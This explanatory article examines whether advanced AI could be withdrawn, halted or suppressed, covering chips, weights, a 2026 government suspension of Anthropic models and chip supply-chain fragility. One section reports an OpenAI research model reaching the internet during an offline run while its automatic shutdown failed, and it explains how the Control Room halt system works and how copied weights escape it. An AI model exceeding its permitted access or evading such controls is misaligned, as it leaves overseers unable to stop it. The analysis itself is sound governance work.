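# Can advanced AI be reversed or suppressed after deployment?

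## What would it mean to reverse or suppress AI?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) today consists mainly of large general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people use for tasks from drafting emails to scientific research. Asking whether AI is reversible means asking whether people who came to regret these systems could get rid of them, or at least stop them from becoming more capable, and how long that would last.

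Much of the public argument relies on the proverb that the genie can't go back in the bottle. Morrison (2025), in the online magazine UnHerd, calls this a naive faith in progress and offers London's electric taxis as a counterexample. A fleet of battery-powered cabs worked the city's streets in 1897, with batteries that a hydraulic lift could swap in minutes, and later disappeared. But people didn't forget how to build electric vehicles, and electric cars now drive on the same streets. The example is useful partly because it is inconclusive, since whether the technology was reversed depends on whether that means it went out of use or was gone for good.

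### Four degrees of reversal

For AI, "back" could mean at least four things:

- *Withdrawal* means ending access to a particular AI model that people already use. In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to shut down or slow models that the government judged too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).
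- A *halt* means stopping the creation of more capable models while existing ones keep running. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose this in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ChatGPT would stay in use under their ban; it just wouldn't change so often.
- *Suppression* means preventing anyone from running advanced AI at all, by law or force, although people still know how to build it. An example would be a treaty under which every country switched off its AI chips and let inspectors from rival states check, a step that Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats as a last resort.
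- *Un-invention* means losing the knowledge and capacity needed to build the technology, so that somebody would have to develop it again. Suppose the advanced chip industry closed for two generations and its engineers died without training successors. A later government that wanted AI chips would have to work out much of the craft afresh.

People often confuse these with one another. "You can't un-invent it" is a common reply to proposals for a halt, but a halt doesn't require anyone to forget anything. People also make the opposite mistake. A company that retires a chatbot has shown that it controls its own servers, which is no evidence that a government could stop a foreign competitor from training a better one. Even a fully successful halt would leave every existing model running, so it would be weak evidence about whether suppression could work. Suppression is also easy to confuse with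 un-invention. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern writes in *Slowing Moore's Law* that without chip factories "the knowledge would be sterile", but the knowledge would still exist, and a new factory would make it usable again.

### What an AI system is made of

A model begins as a design and a very large body of text, images and code. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside the model until it has learned the patterns in that material. When a user asks a question, the model predicts the most likely useful response, as Flynn (2026) explained to the US Senate Banking Committee.

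The adjusted numbers are the model's weights, and for practical purposes they are the model. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Running a finished model is called inference. Some developers release open weights, which means they publish the file for anyone to download. Peter Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive.

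In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues name three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Compute means computing work, often measured in arithmetic operations, or the hardware that does it. Skilled people have to supply and combine all three inputs. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's copy takes nothing away from another's. Hardware is different because people can count it, guard it or refuse to sell it.

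The hardware that matters most is the AI chip, a processor specialised for training and running models. According to Yudkowsky and Soares's companion page, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Nvidia's H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, cost around $30,000 and used about as much power as an average American home. They add that such chips typically do AI work tens to thousands of times faster than an ordinary computer's processor.

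AI chips normally sit in data centres, large buildings with heavy-duty power lines and cooling. The biggest hold hundreds of thousands of chips and use as much electricity as a small city. According to *AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state.

Factories called fabs make the chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines. A handful of other firms make high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers and sits beside the processor.

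### Why new models are easier to stop than existing ones

Peter Barnett estimates that training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few chips can run the trained model. Epoch AI gives tens of thousands of chips for training and "a few dozen" for each running copy.

Training takes far more chips than running a copy because the developer has to process an enormous body of data, repeatedly correcting the model's weights, and wants to finish within months. That requires thousands of connected chips working at once. A running copy needs only enough chips to hold the weights in memory and compute the next response. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen can hold a one-terabyte model. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so four are enough. These rough figures are minimums, since a working system needs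 spare memory and some private models may be larger, but they explain why one source's estimate is "a few" chips and another's is "a few dozen". In either case, the training cluster is at least a few hundred times larger.

To stop the next frontier model, a government has to find and control sites with the power demand of a small city, but to stop an existing model whose weights are outside its developer's control, it has to find a few racks of equipment that could be almost anywhere. Sastry and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to detect which computers are running individual copies. They add that keeping the weights private is only a partial defence, since hackers or insiders could steal them.

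Inference for all of a model's users together generally takes many times more compute than training did. A service with hundreds of millions of users therefore needs big data centres, which are as visible as the ones used for training. Governments could plausibly end mass use of a model by shutting these data centres down, but that would not stop someone from running a small private copy.

The other complication is that developers increasingly get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if each task takes a hundred times more inference, the chips that trained a model can run only a hundredth as many copies of it on release day. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* likewise predicts that each copy will need more compute. This would narrow the gap between the compute needed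 to train a model and the compute needed to run it, but probably not close it. Somebody with a small cluster can often accept slower answers instead of buying more chips. Extra inference also has diminishing returns. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, performance levels off after a certain point, and models trained with more compute still score higher.

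### The stock of chips and the flow of new ones

Proposals to restrict hardware can target the stock of existing AI chips or the flow of new ones from fabs. Closing every advanced fab would end the flow but leave the existing chips running.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts cumulative sales of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Its *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which implies that about three-fifths of it was less than a year old. A typical AI chip probably lasts three to six years, by Epoch AI's estimate, so most of these chips have years of use left.

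Stopping production of new AI chips would not halt AI development. A stock of 15 million H100-equivalents is enough, in theory, for 150 simultaneous training runs of 100,000 chips each. Developers could keep making better models with the chips they have until those wore out or the next model needed more than anyone could assemble. Nor would development be halted by the moratorium on building data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for, and that Representative Sam Liccardo (2026) opposes in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*. It would limit where new chips could go, but existing data centres would keep running. Yudkowsky and Soares think that stopping production of new AI chips would be simple, and that making sure existing chips only run permitted models would be hard but doable.

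### The dependence argument

The case for thinking that people could still reverse AI rests on its dependence on physical things and on skilled workers. In full it goes like this:

1. Advanced AI needs certain inputs: AI chips, fabs to make them, data centres to run them, and people with the skills to do all of this.
2. These inputs are scarce, concentrated in few hands, and visible.
3. Governments can therefore deny them to anyone who wants to build or run advanced AI.
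4. Governments can keep up the denial for as long as it matters.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI needs these inputs. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, calls compute "a core dependency in building large-scale AI".

The evidence for scarcity and concentration is also strong, at least for hardware. Nvidia is another example alongside TSMC and ASML, with over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. China's Huawei will probably produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, according to an estimate Feith (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee. Data centres are also getting easier to spot because the largest ones are growing. The largest had the computing power of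 about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that this maximum doubles every seven months.

The argument is weaker for people than for chips, because talent is harder to count. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that only hundreds or low thousands of people have the skills to improve frontier algorithms, but they concede that a conservative estimate could be far higher, given that the world has tens of millions of software engineers.

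The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, which is a working precedent for denial. But those controls date only from 2022, and they aim to hold back particular countries, not to end AI. Lasting denial is therefore the premise with the least support. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even an advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the chip supply chain, which would be a long delay but not a permanent one. Meanwhile, researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer chips.

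### The rival argument

The opposing case also has four premises:

1. Knowledge and weights copy freely.
2. The hardware to run them is already widespread.
3. Rivals will not stop, so anyone who stops alone falls behind.
4. Society will not want to stop.

If these hold, restrictions can delay advanced AI but can't get rid of it.

The first two premises, free copying and widespread hardware, depend on each other, since stolen weights are useless without chips to run them. Whether the hardware is widespread enough depends on its use. The 29% of AI compute outside the five biggest owners comes to more than four million H100-equivalents, if the same share applies to the 15 million sold. Much of that is presumably in other large data centres that inspectors could find. But running a private copy of a model takes perhaps a dozen chips, and no inspection regime will track millions of chips closely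 enough to notice a dozen missing. The two premises therefore make a strong case that AI can't be completely suppressed and that a model whose weights are public can't be withdrawn. They make a much weaker case that development can't be halted, because the next frontier model has no weights to copy yet.

Rivalry between countries could undermine a halt to AI development. Liccardo argues that no amount of regulation will stop AI development and that slowing down would let China write the rules. Matthew Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the broader claim that any nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. They suggest that whether societies can give up a technology depends on whether it has a comparable substitute. Many countries could restrain nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price, but nuclear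 weapons had no substitute, and several states built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They put AI in the same category as nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the competitive advantage is an illusion if the technology kills whoever builds it. That argument would only deter governments that believe it, and only from building the systems they consider that dangerous.

### Three views

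These premises divide the field into three camps.

The first holds that AI is already irreversible. Its clearest representatives are Matthew Barnett and colleagues, who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They dispute that denial can last, arguing that governments can delay a technology but cannot forgo one with large and immediate advantages. One of their own examples weakens their case. They calculate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. If models follow hardware that closely, withholding the hardware would also withhold the models, at least until better algorithms make up the difference. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects their determinism and argues that people can choose which technologies to develop faster.

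The second view is that AI's physical inputs keep it reversible. Sastry and colleagues come closest to holding it. They dispute the premise that the relevant hardware is widespread, because most frontier training and deployment happens in a fairly small number of data centres, where governments could regulate it. However, they want to steer AI rather than abolish it, and they say that regulating every deployment of a model is neither feasible nor desirable. Their evidence therefore supports a halt much better than it supports suppression.

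The third view is that reversal is possible now but getting harder. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, accepts that the inputs are concentrated today but argues that they will not stay that way unless governments act. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and write that stopping AI "gets harder every month".

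## Can a model be withdrawn once people are using it?

Withdrawal is the mildest of the four degrees of reversal, and whether anyone can do it depends mainly on who holds the model's weights. People use Claude and ChatGPT through the developer's website or app, or through other software that connects to the developer's servers. The model runs in a data centre, and users receive its answers but not its weights. People who download open weights run them on their own or rented chips, and the developer may never know who is using them.

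To withdraw a model completely, somebody has to cut off access, stop the jobs the model is already doing, and then lock up or delete every copy.

| Step | Model on its developer's servers | Model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off access | The developer's servers refuse requests for it | Websites can take the file down, but everyone who downloaded it still has it |
| Stop running jobs | The developer ends them on machines it controls | Each owner has to end their own |
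| Lock up or delete copies | The developer guards or erases the file and its backups | Nobody has a list of the copies |

A developer who regrets publishing a model's weights has very little time to withdraw them. A one-terabyte file, the size of the leading open models, downloads in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit connection. If a developer instead shares the weights with only a limited group, Peter Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop the file from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

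### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Governments had little experience of withdrawing a major model until June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic, which develops Claude, released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that wanted to defend software against attack.

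Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The directive covered people in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

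The directive left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and its customers all shared the same cloud service. It therefore switched both models off for everyone that night. Stan (2026) writes in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this appears to be the first time the US government forced a commercial AI product offline.

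The administration cited national security. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

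Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the technique was narrow, that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. In its later tests, several less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that applying the standard used in this case to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

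Customers lost access to Fable 5 for nineteen days, but they kept every other Claude model, including Opus 4.8, and competitors such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed online. For most purposes, customers therefore had to switch from the best model to the next best, which is a much smaller loss than having no AI.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services. Access through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft was due to follow, and Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations, The Decoder reported that day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding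 requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

Within hours, Fable 5, which Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, was unavailable to all of them. The government didn't need a new law or the company's goodwill. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull the model voluntarily.

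The same legal tool may not work as well next time, though. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, writes that by several accounts this was the first export control aimed at specific AI models instead of hardware. The order restricted only foreigners' access, and it led to a general shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), tells developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey the same order by cutting off foreigners and keeping the model available to Americans.

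The government could also influence OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would temporarily restrict its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). But Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, and a letter from the Commerce Department would not have made it unavailable.

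No one asked Anthropic to delete anything, either. The weights survived, so the company could restore the service within a day of getting permission. The episode is good evidence that a government can close access to a hosted model, but it gives almost no indication of whether a government could get rid of one.

### How often withdrawals last

Organisations have abandoned many smaller AI systems for good. In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies for cases where somebody stopped developing or using a system. They found 91 such cases, dating from 2016 to 2025, among 2,109 entries. In 77 of them (85%), the system was already in use when its owner gave it up.

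Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions. About half of those 81 involved bias or discrimination, and about half involved privacy and security (some involved both). Pressure from users, advocacy groups or journalists contributed to about half of all 91 decisions, legal concerns to about two-fifths, and technical problems to about a quarter. A shortage of money, skills or computing power contributed to only four.

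These proportions probably reflect the database more than AI projects in general, because volunteers compile it from public reports of harm and it mostly contains finished systems that somebody complained about. Chappidi and Singh also surveyed practitioners, who described twelve projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned. Technical difficulties figured in fourteen of these seventeen cases and ethical concerns in only three, and many of the projects had run into trouble before deployment. Even in the database, less than 5% of entries involve abandonment.

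Chappidi and Singh also excluded from their 91 cases any system that its owner had reinstated, so the Fable 5 suspension would not have qualified. They say that reasons like this ruled out many of the cases they reviewed, and they consider "resurrection" a likely outcome for abandoned systems. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but then continued operating them in Pittsburgh. The recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software and kept the rest.

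In these 91 cases, people gave up a particular application, such as an algorithm for predicting criminality or for assigning Italian teachers to schools. Machine learning itself continued, and the organisations often remained interested in it. Several of the surveyed practitioners expected to revisit their project when they had more time or staff, and some organisations had concluded that it was easier to buy a similar system from somebody else. The study is therefore evidence that companies and public bodies can withdraw an application as an ordinary decision and stick to it, but not that they reversed AI.

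### Stopping jobs that are already running

Refusing new requests doesn't stop work already in progress. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, can run for hours without anyone typing anything. Developers also run powerful models internally before releasing them to the public.

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model reached the live internet during a training run that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within fifteen minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

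OpenAI had tightened its rules a month earlier, after a two-week pause in some of its training. Under the new rules, staff had thirty minutes to establish that an alert was a false alarm (Fortune, 2026). If they couldn't, they had to pause the run immediately. The September run continued for about two hours past that limit.

OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company planned to scrap the model involved and start a new training run. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that its fix worked and had tested the system further. This was a temporary halt at one company. It suggests that a leading developer can interrupt its most important work and survive, although OpenAI's competitors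 didn't have to stop and its own chips and staff remained available to resume work.

In November OpenAI described a system that should make such stops faster. *Control Room* describes it as a central register of every job in which a research model produces output, including training, testing and data processing. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the mechanism:

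1. A monitoring model watches the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it detects a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has cancelled the permission, the software refuses, and the job can't continue.

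The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software keeps a temporary record of permissions instead of checking each time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs. The company says its public services run on a more centralised system that already has its own way to take models down.

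The 35 seconds start once a person or monitoring software has decided to stop the job. In September, raising the alert took up to fifteen minutes, so detection could easily take longer than the stop. Control Room also has a more basic limitation. It works because every request passes through software that OpenAI controls, so someone who copied the weights to another computer could run the model without asking for permission.

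### Why deletion is hard to prove

If a government wanted to go further than it did with Fable 5 and make sure nobody could ever switch a model back on, it would have to order the developer to delete the weights and then check whether the developer had done so.

Training alone creates many copies of a model. Developers save checkpoints, which are periodic snapshots of the weights, so that a hardware failure doesn't wipe out weeks of work. A late checkpoint can be nearly as good as the finished model. Large training runs also keep many instances of the weights on different chips at the same time. After release, every running copy needs the weights in memory, and a developer that sells the model through other companies' clouds may also have copies in those companies' data centres.

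An inspector can confirm that a particular disk is blank, but not that no other copy exists. A drive that holds a leading open model is small enough to carry out of the building. Barnett considers whether tamper-proof logs could solve this by recording every copy made during training. He doubts it, because an attacker might still extract the weights by measuring physical traces that the hardware gives off as it computes. The developer, whom the inspectors would be checking, could do this more easily than an outsider. Thieves might also have taken a copy before the inspectors arrived. Barnett concludes that verifiable deletion "is an unsolved problem".

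How much it matters that deletion is hard to verify depends on who needs convincing. For an ordinary product recall, a government could accept the company's word and threaten heavy penalties for lying, and a forgotten backup does no harm if nobody runs it. Rival states would have much less reason to trust each other. If the United States announced that it had deleted a model with major military uses, China could not tell whether that was true and would have an incentive to keep its own equivalent. Barnett therefore argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor the hardware that could run it, and so would face the problem of inspecting data centres. He thinks it would be far cheaper never to train such a model.

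A developer that deleted every copy of a model would still have the training data, the code, the chips and the people who trained it. It could train an equivalent model in perhaps a few months, and probably for less money, since methods improve. Permanently withdrawing a frontier model therefore also requires some kind of halt on training equivalent models.

### What a ban on open weights would recover

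The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the best closed ones. So even if a government permanently withdraws a closed frontier model, people may be able to download a comparable one within a year.

For some abilities, there may be no delay. Moonshot has published the weights of earlier Kimi models, and its Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities described in the Amazon report and reproduce the exploit. By Anthropic's account, switching off Fable 5 therefore didn't remove the ability that had alarmed the government.

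Governments could ban developers from publishing the weights of new models. If every major AI country did this, future models would stay on servers where developers and governments could switch them off, and the models already in circulation would gradually fall behind. Governments could also order websites to remove the old models and cloud companies to stop offering them. This would probably end most casual use, since few people own the dozen AI chips needed to run one.

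A ban on releasing open models would not recover the copies that people already have. Their owners could keep running them indefinitely, and could improve them by training them further on specialised material or letting them compute for longer on each question. The ban would also not prevent the theft of closed models. If only the United States imposed it, it would not cover the most capable open models, because Chinese companies publish them.

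Whether the unrecoverable part matters depends on what the models can do. Barnett's plan for restraining AI would let people keep running today's models, which he does not consider catastrophically dangerous. He is much more worried about the future release of a catastrophically dangerous model, which he classes as "almost impossible" to reverse because such a model could very likely run on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. By comparison, he classes the spread of untracked chips as "difficult" to reverse.

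The case for banning open weights is therefore strongest before anyone has published a dangerous model, but people are also hardest to persuade then, because the models they can download still look fairly safe. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the directive arrived. If Anthropic had published the model's weights on the first day, and the file was about the size of today's leading open models, someone with a one-gigabit connection could have downloaded it more than thirty times by then.

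## How fragile is the supply chain behind AI?

Nobody can recall published weights, but every copy still needs hardware to run on, and AI chips depend on very few suppliers. That concentration is the main reason to think governments could halt AI development or even suppress AI. It also makes the industry look fragile. This was tested in 2026, when the war between Iran, Israel and the United States cut off about a third of the world's helium supply, which chip factories need, and damaged three of Amazon's data centres.

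### From design to data centre

Engineers at Nvidia or a competitor design an AI chip by laying out billions of transistors, using software that comes mostly from three companies. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends the design to TSMC, which builds the chip layer by layer on a disc of very pure silicon. For the finest layers, TSMC uses ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Glass absorbs EUV light, so these machines use extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses, and only the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors.

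TSMC or a partner then packages the chip by mounting the processor and its high-bandwidth memory side by side on a shared base, so that data can move quickly between them. The packaged chips go into servers, which are installed in a data centre with enough power to run them.

| Step | Main suppliers | Rough time to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Many, but some are concentrated: two Japanese firms make about half of all silicon wafers, and Qatar made a third of the helium | Weeks to months, if another source exists |
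| Chip design | Nvidia (about 60% of AI computing power); Google, Amazon, AMD and others | Two to three years for a new design |
| EUV machines | ASML only, with mirrors from Zeiss only | A decade or more |
| Fabrication | TSMC (about 70% of contract chipmaking); Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips | Four to five years for an experienced firm, longer for a new one |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (62%), Micron (21%), Samsung (17%) | About four years for a new plant |
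| Packaging | Mostly TSMC; ASE and Amkor do some | Two to three years |
| Power | Many utilities, but three firms make most large gas turbines | Two years or more for large equipment |

Epoch AI estimated the design share in early 2026. The fabrication share comes from the market researcher TrendForce and the memory shares from Counterpoint Research, both for the second quarter of 2025. TSMC's 70% covers every kind of chip it makes for other companies, and its share of the most advanced AI chips is higher.

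The times are approximate and come from recent projects. ASML had a prototype EUV machine in 2001, but chips made with EUV didn't reach the mass market until 2019. Micron began building a memory fab in Idaho in 2023 and expected its first wafers in 2027. Amkor broke ground on a packaging plant in Arizona in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that buyers waited about two and a half years for a large power transformer.

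Market share is a poor guide to how much damage losing a supplier would do. Nvidia dominates AI chip design, but Google already trains frontier models on its own chips. ASML is much harder to replace, but fabs would keep the EUV machines they have. Losing ASML would therefore stop the industry from expanding well before it stopped production, although the machines need spare parts and specialist maintenance. Losing TSMC would immediately stop most production of advanced AI chips.

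### Gwern's argument from scale

In *Slowing Moore’s Law*, which first appeared in 2012, Gwern argued that this concentration is not a historical accident. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern wanted to know whether governments could slow it down, mainly in order to delay the emulation of human brains on computers. The argument has four steps:

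1. Each generation of fabs costs more than the last. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, and by 2017 TSMC was planning one for about $20 billion.
2. Only a company that sells enormous numbers of chips can recover that much money, so the others drop out. Twenty manufacturers made chips of the 130-nanometre generation, but only five made the 22- and 20-nanometre generation that came about a decade later.
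3. Manufacturers get better and cheaper with practice, so the survivors pull further ahead and small fabs can't compete.
4. Chipmaking therefore ends up at a few huge sites, which governments can find and regulate.

A single fab that TSMC was planning would cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for $25–30 billion in 2012 dollars.

Gwern argues that regulation would slow progress even if it drove chipmaking into many smaller fabs, because those fabs would make worse and more expensive chips. Secret production is also unlikely, because a fab is much harder to hide than a drug lab. It needs vast clean rooms, tens of megawatts of power and a great deal of water.

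The first three steps have held up well. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now make chips at or near the leading edge, down from five companies. But Gwern also cited forecasts that new fabs would become unprofitable between 2015 and 2025, which would have ended Moore's law without any regulation. That didn't happen, largely because AI created so much demand. Sales of chipmaking equipment in the third quarter of 2026 were 45% higher than a year earlier, according to the industry association SEMI (2026).

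The fourth step is less secure. A few large sites are easy to find, but a government can only regulate the ones it has power over, so the argument works only if every country with advanced fabs cooperates. Gwern thought China was very unlikely to cooperate, because its government depends on economic growth and tends to see international agreements as a Western tool. An earlier writer, Berglas, proposed outlawing the production of faster computers for similar reasons, but later decided that restricting hardware wouldn't work.

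### New fabs in Arizona, Japan and China

Several governments have since paid to bring chipmaking home, which tests whether economies of scale really do keep it in so few hands.

TSMC announced a fab in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It has since raised its planned investment in the state to $165 billion. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC unveiled the first Arizona-made wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The project makes the chip supply less vulnerable to an earthquake or a war in Taiwan. It does little to weaken Gwern's argument, since the same company owns the fab and fills it with the same ASML machines. It arguably makes chipmaking easier to govern, because the US government can now directly regulate some of TSMC's most advanced production.

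Japan has subsidised a TSMC fab in Kumamoto, which opened in 2024 and makes older kinds of chips for products such as cars and cameras. It has also given more than $10 billion to Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make the most advanced chips. Rapidus made working prototype transistors of the 2-nanometre generation in July 2025 and planned mass production for 2027. This is very fast for a new firm, but it relied on technology from IBM and an EUV machine from ASML. The prototype also doesn't show that Rapidus can make millions of chips at a price customers will pay, and Gwern would expect it to struggle with that.

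China is the hardest case for the argument, because it is trying to replace the whole chain rather than just add a fab. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine there, so SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. In September 2023 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had made this way. Few private companies would choose such an expensive method if they could buy EUV machines, but the Chinese government is willing to pay for a supply chain of its own.

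China is also developing its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Economies of scale make an independent supply chain very expensive but not impossible. They keep companies from building one, because companies need to make a profit, but they are a weaker barrier to a large state that regards advanced chips as a matter of national security.

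### The helium shock

Chip factories blow helium across the back of each wafer to carry heat away, and use it to find leaks and carry other gases. No other gas can replace it at a reasonable price. Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, as a by-product of natural gas at its Ras Laffan complex. On 2 March 2026, after Iranian attacks, Qatar's state gas company halted production there. More strikes later that month caused damage that the company expected would take years to repair. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, Qatar's only sea route out.

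Many people expected the helium shortage to hurt chipmakers soon. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* warned that it would affect fabs within weeks, and cited a consultant who believed that chipmakers could store about six weeks' supply. Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, reported on 21 March that another consultant, Phil Kornbluth, also expected the shortage to hit within weeks. About 200 of the special containers used for liquid helium were stuck in the Middle East, and few spares existed because each costs about $1 million. South Korea, home of the two largest memory makers, had bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar. Taiwan was even more exposed, with nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports coming from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

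Some experts were less worried. Kornbluth pointed out that in a shortage, suppliers serve critical industries such as chipmaking first, and other experts Chan interviewed thought a full-blown crisis unlikely. Dan Hutcheson, an analyst at TechInsights, had predicted in March that chipmakers would cope. Ten weeks into the war, *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) reported "still no measurable effects" on the industry's sales or production.

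Later figures support Hutcheson. Silicon wafer shipments in the second quarter, the first full one after the strikes, were 7.4% higher than a year earlier (Evertiq, *Worldwide silicon wafer shipments increase 7.4% in Q2 2026*, 2026). In the third quarter they were up 13.4% (Evertiq, *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens*, 2026). Chip revenue rose 24.1% between the second and third quarters (Chen, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, 2026), but wafer shipments are a better measure here because revenue also rises when shortages push up prices. Shipments count blank silicon on its way to fabs, including fabs that make cheap chips for washing machines, and they don't measure how much faster output would have grown with plenty of helium. But a severe shortage would very probably have shown up in them.

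The warnings turned out to be wrong partly because helium stockpiles, which were larger than outsiders had thought, lasted the industry through the first few months. TSMC had more than two months' supply and the South Korean government had secured about four, according to TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026).

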